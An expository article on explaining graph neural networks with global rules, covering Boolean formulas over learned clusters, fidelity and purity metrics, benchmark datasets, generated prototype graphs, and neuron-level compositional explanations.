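# Explaining neural networks by global rules: Boolean formulas over learned clusters and rules in natural language

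## What a global rule explanation is and how it is scored

A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule or the papers and references of a citation network. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies graphs, or the nodes inside one, by repeatedly passing information between connected nodes. Chemists use GNNs to screen drug candidates, and banks can use them to look for fraud. Like other neural networks, a GNN outputs an answer without a reason that a person could check.

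A global rule explanation is a short logical formula that summarises how a trained network treats a whole class of inputs. For a network that predicts whether a chemical causes mutations, the rule might be "the molecule contains a nitro group and a ring of six carbon atoms". Since 2020, researchers have built such rules, mostly for graph neural networks (GNNs), from clusters found in the network's internal representations and from vocabularies written by people or language models.

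### Message passing and embeddings

Most GNNs follow a scheme that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out after noticing that at least eight earlier models were variants of it. Every node starts with a vector of numbers, its features, which for an atom might encode the element. In each round, or layer, a node collects messages from its neighbours and uses them to update its own vector. The textbook chapter *The Graph Neural Network Model* gives the simplest version:

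$$h_u^{(k)} = \sigma\Big(W_{\text{self}}\,h_u^{(k-1)} + W_{\text{neigh}}\sum_{v \in N(u)} h_v^{(k-1)} + b\Big)$$

Here $h_u^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $u$ after round $k$, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vector $b$, while $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function.

Suppose three nodes in a row, A–B–C, have the single features 1, 2 and 4. If both matrices are 1 and $b$ and $\sigma$ are left out, each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. After one round A holds 1 + 2 = 3, B holds 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, and C holds 4 + 2 = 6. After a second round they hold 10, 16 and 13. A has no edge to C, but C's starting value has reached it through B. If C had started at 5, A would have ended at 11 instead of 10.

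A node's embedding is its vector after the last round. After $k$ rounds, it contains information only from within $k$ steps of the node. Nodes whose surroundings affect the network in the same way end up close together in the embedding space, so researchers look for clusters there.

In node classification, the network uses each node's embedding to predict that node's class, such as the topic of a paper in a citation network. In graph classification, it first pools all the node embeddings into one vector, usually by taking their sum or mean (39 or 13 in the example), and then predicts a single class for the whole graph, such as "mutagenic".

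The way a network combines neighbours' features limits which rules can be true of it. Suppose A, B and C all start with the feature 1. If each node adds the sum of its neighbours' features to its own, one round produces 2, 3 and 2, which distinguishes the middle node from the others. If each node adds the average instead, all three end at 2. According to the chapter, averaging can make it hard or impossible to tell nodes with many neighbours from nodes with few. A rule such as "has at most seven neighbours" might still predict an averaging network's output quite well, through some correlation with the features, while being wrong about how the network produces that output.

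### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one prediction. *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines a global explanation as the conditions under which a GNN assigns any input to a particular class. A local explanation for a GNN is usually a subgraph. GNNExplainer, a popular method from 2019, deletes as many edges and features as possible without changing the prediction, and what remains is the explanation. For a mutagenic molecule, that might be a nitro group. But a dataset of four thousand molecules yields four thousand such fragments, and somebody still has to work out what they have in common.

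Both of these can be factual or counterfactual. A factual explanation identifies what in the input supports the prediction ("this molecule has a nitro group"). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the prediction ("without this oxygen atom the model would class it as harmless"). *GCFX* (2026) describes a method for finding global counterfactuals that searches the neighbourhood of all the inputs in a class for altered graphs that flip the prediction, then keeps a small set that covers as many inputs as possible.

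A post hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model whose own decision process is readable. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) presents a graph classifier whose final step is a logical rule over how often certain patterns occur, with conditions such as "at least two". In *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2026) insert a layer of concepts into an ordinary GNN and let a sparse weighted sum of concept scores decide the class. They argue that strict logical rules cannot show how much each concept contributed. In models like these, the explanation matches the decision process more closely, or exactly, but they cannot explain a GNN that has already been trained.

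According to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), most GNN explainers are factual, local and post hoc. Global rules are usually also factual and post hoc, and many methods derive them from local explanations. For example, in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) first compute, for each node, a minimal set of node-feature pairs that is enough to preserve its predicted class. They then train decision trees on these sets and extract global rules from the trees.

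### Rules in Boolean form

A Boolean rule uses three operators to combine concepts that are each true or false of a given input. "X AND Y" (X ∧ Y) is true when both parts are true, "X OR Y" (X ∨ Y) when at least one is, and "NOT X" (¬X) when X is false. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that counts a molecule as mutagenic when it has a nitro group AND a six-carbon ring. The rule is false for a molecule with the ring but no nitro group, so that molecule does not count as mutagenic.

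Most of the rules in this field come in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs. Any Boolean rule has such a form, and there is a mechanical way to find it. Suppose that the concepts are "contains a house", "contains a wheel" and "contains a grid", three small network shapes, and that a class should contain exactly the graphs with two of the three. Three concepts have eight combinations of true and false. List them all, keep those that belong to the class (three, in this case), write each as an AND with a NOT before every absent concept, and join the results with OR:

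(house ∧ wheel ∧ ¬grid) ∨ (house ∧ grid ∧ ¬wheel) ∨ (wheel ∧ grid ∧ ¬house)

A reader can take the brackets, or clauses, one at a time, because satisfying any one of them is enough to put a graph in the class. Authors often shorten clauses to save space. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2022) drop every NOT in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* and treat any concept a clause omits as absent. Under that convention, (house ∧ wheel) ∨ (house ∧ grid) ∨ (wheel ∧ grid) is the same rule as the long formula. Taken literally, it also accepts graphs with all three shapes, so a reader who does not know the convention will misapply it.

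Concepts can describe behaviour as well as shapes. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues imagine a rule for fraudulent accounts in a payment network that is an AND of three conditions in ordinary English: the average transaction is under $100, the account makes more than ten transactions a week, and this frequency differs from that of most of its neighbours.

### Fidelity, accuracy, purity and length

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule gives the same class as the model. Accuracy, when the word refers to a rule, is the share on which it gives the true label. Suppose that a GNN has classified ten molecules and someone proposes the rule "mutagenic if and only if there is a nitro group":

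| Molecules | Rule | Model | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | mutagenic | mutagenic | mutagenic |
| 4 | mutagenic | mutagenic | harmless |
| 5 | mutagenic | harmless | mutagenic |
| 6 | harmless | mutagenic | mutagenic |
| 7, 8, 9 | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| 10 | harmless | harmless | mutagenic |

The rule differs from the model on molecules 5 and 6, so its fidelity is 8 out of 10. It differs from the labels on molecules 4, 6 and 10, so its accuracy is 7 out of 10. On molecules 4 and 10 the rule repeats the model's errors, as an explanation of the model should. On molecule 5 the rule matches the label but not the model, which raises its accuracy and lowers its fidelity.

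Researchers measure fidelity on different objects. Azzolin and colleagues train a small neural network to imitate the GNN, extract their formula from that imitator, and report the imitator's agreement with the GNN as fidelity. In *GraphTrail*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues (2024) score the formula itself. Geng and colleagues score the rule in the final form that the reader sees, and call this data-grounded fidelity. When each class has its own rule, an input may satisfy none of the rules or several at once. Azzolin and colleagues (for accuracy) and Geng and colleagues (for fidelity) count every such case as an error.

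A rule can also score high without explaining anything. If a model classifies 90 of 100 molecules as mutagenic, the rule that every molecule is mutagenic has a fidelity of 90%. One remedy is to give the two classes equal weight by computing the agreement separately for the inputs that the model puts in each class and averaging the two figures. The constant rule then scores 50% however unbalanced the data are, because it agrees with the model on 100% of one class and 0% of the other. The baseline for a class-weighted score on a two-class task is therefore 50%. Geng and colleagues, who weight by class, report 50.00% with no variation over three runs for GraphTrail's rules on one set of molecules. None of the fragments in those rules was a valid piece of a molecule, so the score is consistent with a rule that is never true.

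A fidelity score means little without the model's accuracy, because a poor model can be too easy to explain. A graph attention network that Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues trained on a synthetic two-class dataset had an accuracy of 0.5, and their formula for it had a fidelity of 1.00. If the network put every graph in the same class, as its accuracy suggests, a rule that always gives that class would have had the same fidelity.

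Concept purity is a score for the clusters behind a rule: do the members of one cluster show the same pattern? *GCExplainer* (2021) introduced it as a graph edit distance, the least number of changes that turn one member into another, so 0 is the best score. This distance is expensive to compute. Azzolin and colleagues therefore label every member by the shape it shows and take the share of the commonest label:

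$$\text{purity}(C) = \frac{\text{members of } C \text{ with the commonest label}}{\text{all members of } C}$$

A cluster of eight houses and two grids has a purity of 0.8, and here 1 is the best score. Papers call both measures "purity", although their scales run in opposite directions. The second version also depends on the labels. Azzolin and colleagues label all fragments that match no known shape "Others", so a cluster of unrelated fragments with that label would count as perfectly pure.

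Researchers use rule length as a proxy for readability. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues count operators and variables together, so the long house-wheel-grid formula above has a length of 20 (nine concept mentions and eleven operators). *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) counts only terms and reports explanations with fewer than three terms. Neither count measures whether a reader can tell what the terms stand for.

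### The benchmark datasets

BAMultiShapes is the dataset with a known correct rule. Azzolin and colleagues made it from 1,000 random graphs, averaging about 40 nodes, and attached up to three shapes at random positions: a house (a square with a triangle on top), a wheel (a ring around a hub) and a grid. Class 1 contains the graphs with exactly two of the three shapes. Class 0 contains plain graphs, graphs with one shape, and graphs with all three. The class depends on the combination of shapes, so a formula can express the rule but a list of important shapes cannot. A GNN trained on these labels may have learned something other than this rule, in which case a faithful explanation should differ from it.

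MUTAG and Mutagenicity contain 188 and 4,337 real molecules, respectively, and the task in both is to predict whether a compound causes mutations. Nitro groups (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) are a known sign of mutagenicity, and explainers get credit for recovering them. Compounds with three or more fused rings also tend to be more mutagenic, and Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues cite chemical research in which it takes eight different substructures to identify 75% of the mutagens in Mutagenicity. The mutagenic class is class 1 in MUTAG but class 0 in Mutagenicity, which can cause confusion when comparing rules across papers.

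MUTAG's small size and the limited accuracy of the models trained on Mutagenicity affect how much a score on either dataset can show. Holding out the usual fifth of MUTAG leaves about 38 molecules for testing, so each one changes a rule's fidelity by more than two and a half percentage points. On Mutagenicity, the nine GNN variants that Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues trained classified only 75% to 80% of the test molecules correctly, so a rule that matched one of them perfectly would still misclassify at least one molecule in five.

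Other graph-classification datasets used alongside these include NCI1, with 4,110 molecules labeled for anticancer activity; BBBP, with 2,050 molecules labeled for whether they cross the blood-brain barrier; and IMDB-BINARY, with 1,000 networks of film actors. Node classification uses single large networks, ranging from the citation graph TAGCora, with 2,708 papers, to ogbn-arxiv, with 169,343.

### Two demands on a rule

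Armgaan, Jain and colleagues say an explanation should accurately reflect how the model decides and be understandable to people. A practical test of understanding is whether someone who has read a rule can work out which class it assigns to a new molecule.

These demands conflict. Any chemist can apply the rule "mutagenic if it has a nitro group", but in the example above it gave a different answer from the model on two molecules out of ten. Adding clauses would close the gap but make the formula too long for anyone to keep in mind. The choice of concepts involves the same trade-off. The units closest to a GNN's calculation are computation trees, which branch from a node to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on. Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues concede that a formula over these trees is harder to read than one over subgraphs.

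A formula over learned clusters is even harder for a reader to interpret. It might be P1 ∨ (P0 ∧ P1), where P0 and P1 are regions of an embedding space, and checking whether P1 holds for a new molecule requires running the networks that define it. Before a chemist can use the formula, someone must replace P1 with a picture or a description, a step known as grounding. The chemist then applies that replacement, so any fidelity score computed before grounding is for a different rule from the one the chemist uses.

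## Explanations by picture: prototype graphs and clusters of examples, 2019 to 2021

The first global explanations of GNNs were pictures, so they had no formula to ground. Some showed an artificial graph that the network assigns to a class with high confidence. Others showed a few real subgraphs with similar embeddings. Researchers proposed Boolean rules partly to supply what these pictures leave out, and they still compare new rules with the pictures.

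### Generating a graph that maximises a class score

Researchers could already make such a picture for an image classifier by starting from random pixels and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the score of a class. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *XGNN* that this method does not carry over to graphs, because an edge is either present or absent and cannot be adjusted slightly.

XGNN instead builds a graph one edge at a time, starting from a single node such as a carbon atom. At each step a second neural network, the generator, picks a node in the current graph and connects it either to another node already there or to a new one from a list of allowed types. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, in which steps that earn a high reward become more likely. The reward for step $t$ is

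$$R_t = \Big(p_{t+1} - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_1 \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(p^{(i)}_{\text{final}} - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

Here $p_{t+1}$ is the probability of the target class that the GNN outputs for the new graph, and $\ell$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.4 and a probability of 0.3 contributes −0.2. For the middle term, the generator completes the graph $m$ times (ten in the experiments), so that the total also depends on the graphs the step can lead to. The last term penalizes breaking rules Yuan and colleagues wrote by hand: at most one edge between two nodes, a maximum number of nodes and, for molecules, no atom with more bonds than its valency allows. If the total is negative, XGNN undoes the step.

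Yuan and colleagues first tried this on a GNN that separates graphs with cycles from graphs without. All the graphs XGNN generated for the cyclic class contained cycles, and none of those for the other class did. On MUTAG, the graphs generated for the mutagenic class had carbon rings and nitro groups, which fits the chemistry. Those for the non-mutagenic class often contained chlorine, and combinations of chlorine, bromine and fluorine always led to that class. But when Yuan and colleagues started the generator from other atoms, it also produced mutagenic graphs with chlorine. They suggest that this might reveal a weakness in the GNN. It could equally be that chlorine never decided the class and they had read too much into the first pictures.

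*GNNInterpreter* does away with the generator. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, give every possible edge a probability between 0 and 1, which makes small adjustments possible again, and adjust the probabilities to maximise

$$\text{class score} + \mu \cdot \text{similarity to the average embedding of the class}$$

The second part favours graphs whose embeddings resemble those of real members of the class, which replaces the hand-written rules. On MUTAG, the method took 12 seconds per class, compared with 128 for XGNN. The method's mutagenic graph contained five nitro groups, while XGNN's contained one. Wang and Shen also tried and failed to reproduce XGNN's results on cyclic graphs.

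Without the similarity term, the class score rose much higher and the nitro groups disappeared. The graph with the highest score is therefore a poor guide to how the network treats real molecules. Keeping the term does not fully solve the problem. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two graphs for the non-mutagenic class with probabilities of nearly 100% and similarities above 0.9. In one, almost every node has an edge to every other node, and the other is a plain chain.

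Yue and colleagues therefore train their generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated graphs from real ones. They also check the number of edges per node and reject any graph more than three standard deviations from the average. For non-mutagenic molecules in MUTAG, the average is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.044, so the accepted range is about 0.99 to 1.25. A chain of 18 atoms has 17 edges, or 0.94 per atom, so it is rejected.

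Such checks make the graphs more realistic, but they also hide the fact that the network classifies that chain as non-mutagenic with near certainty. Even a realistic graph can mislead. In *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025) object to all generated explanations because a high-scoring pattern need not be the reason for the model's predictions on real data.

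### Clustering real examples

Taking the pictures from the data avoids impossible graphs. The idea came from image classification, where *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ACE. ACE cuts 50 images of one class into pieces at three resolutions, so the pieces range from textures to whole objects. It runs each piece through the classifier and records the activations in a late layer. It then groups pieces with similar activations using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number *k* of clusters around their centres. Finally, it ranks the clusters by importance, measured as the share of the class's images whose score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards those of the cluster.

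Ghorbani and colleagues tested the clusters on 30 people. Participants correctly identified the odd one out among six image pieces 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less about what the clusters meant. When they had to describe a cluster in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

The clusters revealed surprising behaviour. The most important one for the class "basketball" showed players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images and found jerseys in 48 of them. They also pasted pieces from each class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of the resulting images correctly, so the arrangement of the parts hardly mattered for those classes, which the clusters alone would not have revealed.

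*GCExplainer* applied the same approach to GNNs in 2021. After message passing, each node's activations already reflect its surroundings, so the method does not need to cut the graph into pieces. It runs k-means on the node activations from the last message-passing layer and treats each cluster as a concept. To show a concept, it draws the five nodes nearest the cluster's centre, each with its neighbours up to *n* steps away. The user chooses *n* and the number of clusters, *k*.

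One test was BA-Shapes, a single graph of 700 nodes in which 80 house-shaped subgraphs are attached to a random network. The task is to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as part of the network. The clusters were finer than these classes. Some differed only in whether the edge attaching the house to the network was on the near or the far side of the node.

GCExplainer's purity score, the graph edit distance between the subgraphs of one cluster, depends on how the user draws them. With ten clusters on BA-Shapes, the average is 3.375 when the subgraphs extend two steps from the node and 5.500 when they extend three, although the clusters are the same. Its other score, completeness, does not depend on the drawings. It is the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts an input's label from its cluster alone. On BA-Shapes, completeness rose from 0.810 with five clusters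 to 0.964 with ten.

| Dataset | Completeness | GNN accuracy | Average purity (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 |
| BA-Community (two BA-Shapes graphs joined) | 0.678 | 0.990 | 4.923 |
| BA-Grid (grids instead of houses) | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 |
| REDDIT-BINARY (discussion threads) | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 |

Completeness is closer to accuracy than to fidelity, because the tree predicts the task's label, not the GNN's answer. According to *GCExplainer*, the low score on Mutagenicity indicates that there were too few clusters to capture all the concepts. Magister and Liò (2026), in *Concept Graph Convolutions*, point out another problem, which is that the tree had to predict a whole molecule's class from the cluster of a single atom. They instead give the tree the number of the graph's nodes in each cluster. With this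 change, a standard GNN on Mutagenicity had a completeness of 72.5% and an accuracy of 75.6%. The gap is much smaller than the 16 points in the table, but mostly because this GNN was less accurate.

Magister and Liò also argue that clustering finished embeddings leaves message passing unexplained. They propose a GNN layer that passes messages between concepts and can show how much attention each neighbour gets. In one example from BA-Shapes, a node at the bottom of a house gives weights of 0.48 and 0.34 to its two neighbours in the house and 0.18 to a neighbour outside it. Although these weights look sensible, the layer had learned to base only a tenth of its final weighting on attention, and it had assigned all three neighbours the same concept. Magister and Liò themselves advise caution in interpreting the scores.

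With k-means, somebody must choose the number of clusters in advance. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (Teufel and Friederich, 2024) instead uses an algorithm that detects dense regions and determines the number itself. It also trains the GNN to make the clusters more meaningful. The network marks the parts of each graph that support its prediction. Contrastive learning then pulls together the embeddings of slightly altered copies of the same marked fragment and pushes apart those of fragments from different graphs. For each cluster, a genetic algorithm searches for the smallest graph whose embedding stays close to the cluster's centre by randomly deleting nodes and edges from the member graphs. The method requires its own architecture, so it cannot explain an existing GNN of another kind.

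On a mutagenicity dataset of about 6,500 molecules, Teufel and Friederich found more relevant chemical groups than earlier global explainers had. Besides nitro groups and fused rings, their clusters for the mutagenic class included aromatic amines, azides and epoxides, all of which Kazius, McGuire and Bursi had linked to mutagenicity in 2005. Their clusters for the non-mutagenic class included trifluoromethyl and sulfonic acid groups, which the 2005 study lists as possibly detoxifying. However, haloalkenes appeared as evidence for both classes, and on a synthetic dataset with only two relevant shapes, the method returned 14 clusters. Teufel and Friederich also used the language model GPT-4 to suggest why each structure in a water-solubility dataset affects solubility. In one case, GPT-4 mistook an aromatic amine for a pyridine, which has its nitrogen inside the ring, and explained the wrong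 structure.

### What pictures show and what they leave out

A chemist recognises a drawn nitro group at once. Pictures also show position well. A drawing with one node coloured in is easier to read than "a bottom corner of a house, on the side away from the edge that joins it to the network". A cluster of real examples shows how much a pattern varies, which a single generated graph cannot.

Logical relations are much harder to draw. For example, one class in BAMultiShapes consists of graphs that contain exactly two of three shapes: a house, a wheel and a grid. A picture of a graph with a house and a wheel is a correct example, but it does not show that a grid could replace either shape, that one shape alone is not enough, or that adding a grid would take the graph out of the class.

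More pictures can cover alternatives and combinations of shapes, but only if there are few shapes. In a synthetic dataset from Teufel and Friederich, one shape lowers a graph's score by 1 and another lowers it by 2. Their method found a cluster for each shape and a third for graphs with both, which it correctly assigned a contribution of −3. Covering every combination of ten shapes this way would take 1,023 clusters.

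Pictures, however many there are, cannot easily show that a class depends on the absence of a structure. Wang and Shen's generated graph for the non-mutagenic class had no oxygen atoms and no distinctive pattern, yet the GNN assigned it to that class with probability 1. Perhaps the network treats molecules as harmless unless it finds something like a nitro group. But the graph lacks many other structures too, and nothing in it indicates that the missing oxygen is what matters. A rule can express this condition directly by including "NOT nitro group".

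It is also unclear how far a drawn pattern generalises. A drawing of a node with five neighbours fits "exactly five", "at least three" and "at most seven". Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, found this problem with a GNN that classifies networks of film actors as action or romance. The GNN relied heavily on how many neighbours a node had, but nobody could have inferred this from XGNN's graphs. XGNN never produced a graph for romance that scored above 0.8, or a graph for action with more than one node.

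Their broader objection is that viewers must interpret a generated graph themselves, so two people can draw different conclusions from it and each may see what they expect. The pictures can also change between runs. Xuanyuan and colleagues saw no carbon rings in XGNN's mutagenic graphs, although Yuan and colleagues had reported them.

Wang and Shen tested such an interpretation on a GNN that recognised small coloured shapes with 99.6% accuracy. One of the shapes, called House-X, was a house with crossed diagonals. The graph that GNNInterpreter generated for this class was not a House-X, although the GNN gave it a probability of 1. Wang and Shen compared it with the real House-X and guessed that the network only checked how many neighbours of other colours each node had. They wrote this guess down as a rule in words, found nine shapes that satisfied it, including the real House-X, and attached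 each shape to the same 5,000 graphs. The GNN classified 4,990 of the graphs with the real House-X as House-X, and between 2,749 and 4,403 of the graphs with each of the other eight shapes. The rule had therefore exposed a real flaw in the network, but it was incomplete, because there were still many graphs with these eight shapes that the GNN did not classify as House-X.

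## Rules built from a vocabulary that people write, 2020 to 2023

Wang and Shen put their rule into words only after studying a generated graph, but other researchers start with the words. They list simple concepts, such as "is an oxygen atom" or "has more than five neighbours", and a computer searches for the combination that best matches what the network does. The resulting formula is readable because people wrote every term in it.

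The search usually explains one neuron at a time. In a GNN, a neuron is one position in the nodes' vectors, so it has one value, called its activation, for each node. In an image network, it has one for each region of the image.

### Matching a formula to a neuron

The method comes from image recognition. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) gave each neuron the one label that matched it best. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) replaced the label with a logical formula. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognise scenes such as streets and bathrooms. They probed the network with images that people had labelled pixel by pixel, using 1,105 concepts for scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

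For each neuron, Mu and Andreas set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of its activations exceed. The pixels above the threshold are the neuron's active region, $N$. They compare this region with the pixels $C$ that a concept covers, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}(N, C) = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N \cup C|}$$

If a neuron is active on pixels 1, 2 and 3 and a concept covers pixels 2, 3 and 4, they share two of the four pixels involved, so the IoU is 0.5 (a perfect match is 1).

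A beam search then builds the formula. It ranks single concepts by IoU and keeps the ten best. It joins each of these to other concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a set length. For one neuron, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-term formula that included bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17.

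Averaged over all neurons, the IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Even the longer formulas typically shared only about a tenth of their combined area with the neuron's active region. Beam search can miss better formulas because it discards a good pair of concepts if neither is among the ten best on its own. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, compared it with an exact search. Where labelled concepts can overlap, as a colour and an object do, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available.

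Despite the low scores, Mu and Andreas could use some formulas to predict mistakes. One neuron that supports the class "swimming hole" matched (water OR river) AND NOT blue. When they turned the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network changed its answer to "grotto". They also predicted a mistake in a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it counted towards the answer "contradiction". The network correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered "contradiction".

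The image network was more accurate on inputs that activated its well-described neurons (a correlation of 0.31), but the sentence network was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60), so a neuron that is easy to describe is not necessarily a good one. Mu and Andreas explain that judging sentences takes more than a few simple conditions on words, so a neuron that closely fits such conditions is probably relying on a shortcut.

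### Carrying the method over to graphs

Xuanyuan and colleagues adapted this search to GNNs in 2022. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls their method GCneuron. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues later used GCneuron as a baseline for node classification.

A concept is interpretable, by their definition, if it has a description in ordinary language that would let a practitioner accurately predict, for any graph, which nodes the concept is true of. For example, "has exactly one neighbour" is interpretable, but "lies in the third cluster of the embedding space" is not. The definition does not cover how closely a concept matches a neuron.

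The vocabulary consists of base concepts, each of which is true or false of a node:

| Base concept | True of a node that | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| is(O) | is an oxygen atom | MUTAG |
| next-to(O,O) | has two oxygen neighbours | MUTAG |
| degree-is(3) | has exactly three neighbours | MUTAG |
| nb-degree-is(3) | has a neighbour with exactly three neighbours | MUTAG |
| degree-greater(5) | has more than five neighbours | IMDB-BINARY |

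Xuanyuan and colleagues wrote a separate list of conditions for each dataset, choosing ones that people without specialist knowledge could understand. They also fixed the operators and the maximum formula length. The search finds the formula for each neuron. What a neuron responds to, and how much it counts towards each class, depends on the GNN's training, not on the vocabulary.

IoU treats all active nodes alike, so Xuanyuan and colleagues multiply it by the share of the neuron's activation that the concept captures. For a concept $C$ and a neuron $k$, the score is

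$$\text{score}(C, k) = \max_{\tau} \; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{G \in D} \frac{|C_G \cap N_G|}{|C_G \cup N_G|} \cdot \frac{\text{activation of } k \text{ on the nodes in } C_G}{\text{activation of } k \text{ on all nodes of } G}$$

Here $D$ is the set of training graphs, $C_G$ contains the nodes of graph $G$ for which the concept is true, and $N_G$ contains the nodes on which the neuron's activation exceeds the threshold $\tau$.

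Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group attached. It has nine atoms, not counting hydrogen, which is not in the vocabulary. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on the nitrogen, 3 on each of the two oxygens, 2 on the carbon that holds the nitro group, and 0 on the other five carbons. The activations total 12, and four atoms are active at a threshold of 1.

| Formula | IoU | Share of activation | Score |
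|---|---|---|---|
| is(O) | 2/4 = 0.50 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 0.25 |
| next-to(N) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.50 |
| is(O) ∨ next-to(O,O) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 0.63 |
| is(N) ∨ next-to(N) | 4/4 = 1.00 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| degree-is(1) ∨ degree-is(3) | 4/4 = 1.00 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second and third formulas each match three of the four active atoms, so they have the same IoU. The third scores higher because the carbon it misses has an activation of 2, while the nitrogen the second misses has an activation of 4.

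The last two formulas both fit perfectly, although one is about nitrogen and the other only about numbers of neighbours. The search can choose between them only by using other molecules, such as toluene, which has a single carbon attached to the ring in place of the nitro group. In toluene, the nitrogen formula is true of no atom and the other is true of two. If two properties always occurred together in the training graphs, the search could not determine which one the neuron responds to.

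The beam search works as it does for images and again keeps ten candidates. It tries several thresholds for each formula and uses the one with the best average. This makes the scores somewhat inflated compared with those of Mu and Andreas, who fixed the threshold in advance.

To explain a class, Xuanyuan and colleagues use the last step of the GNN, which adds up each neuron's activation over all nodes, multiplies each sum by a weight for each class, and picks the class with the highest total. They select the neurons with a positive weight for the class and report the best formula for each. They also show the graph in which each neuron is most active and colour the graph's nodes by their importance.

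### What the neurons responded to

On MUTAG, one neuron was active on nitro groups and another on carbon rings. The carbon-ring neurons typically had much larger weights. Other neurons counted towards the non-mutagenic class, for which pictures had been least informative. One of these appeared to be active on every part of a molecule outside carbon rings and nitro groups.

The name "carbon ring" is an interpretation, because the vocabulary for MUTAG has no term for a ring. All its concepts describe an atom, its neighbours, or how many neighbours those neighbours have. An atom in the middle of a long carbon chain can meet the same conditions as an atom in a ring. Xuanyuan and colleagues evidently recognised the ring from the highlighted molecules, so a reader who had only the formula might not identify it.

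On IMDB-BINARY, where each graph is a network of film actors, almost all active neurons depended on how many neighbours an actor had. One was active on actors with at most seven neighbours and was strong evidence for action films. Another was active on actors with at most five and was strong evidence for romance. Many neurons matched their formula perfectly, with a score of 1. Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that the GNN distinguishes the genres by subtle differences in the size of small groups of actors.

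The exact numbers depend partly on the vocabulary. It contained "more than 1", "more than 3", "more than 5" and so on, so the search could choose a limit of five or seven but could not return "at most six". A perfect score would rule out a different limit only if enough actors in the data had exactly six neighbours.

Each graph in REDDIT-BINARY is an online thread whose nodes are users, and the GNN has to separate question-and-answer threads from discussions. One neuron responded to a few users who each replied to many others, like experts answering questions. Another responded to users more than one step away from any busy user, and it counted against the discussion class. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest this is because people in a discussion reply to each other repeatedly, and since each person is a single node, a long exchange does not produce a long chain.

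The lists also contain repetition, since at least three neurons in the MUTAG model detected nitro groups, with slightly different formulas. In the IMDB-BINARY model, some neurons that detected actors with many neighbours had positive weights for both genres, so their descriptions explain little about how the GNN chooses between the two.

### When the best match is a poor one

The search returns the best-fitting formula it finds for every neuron, even if the fit is poor. On MUTAG and REDDIT-BINARY, most scores were closer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1, and the neurons that did most to separate the classes also scored around 0.5. A formula scores about 0.5 if its IoU is 0.7 and it captures 70% of the activation. Xuanyuan and colleagues consider this good enough for an explanation, but they did not test whether a person could use such a formula to predict where the neuron is active.

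Xuanyuan and colleagues trained models for between 1 and 400 epochs, or passes through the data, and the neurons' interpretability scores generally fell with longer training. On MUTAG, models trained for 100 and 400 epochs were equally accurate on the test set, but one had significantly more interpretable neurons. On REDDIT-BINARY, accuracy improved during the first 50 epochs with little loss of interpretability. After that, interpretability dropped sharply while accuracy barely improved. In ten-layer GNNs, the average score also fell from the early layers to the later ones.

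These results suggest stopping training early if an explanation matters. A high score is also no evidence that a neuron has learned something useful, since barely trained networks tended to score highest.

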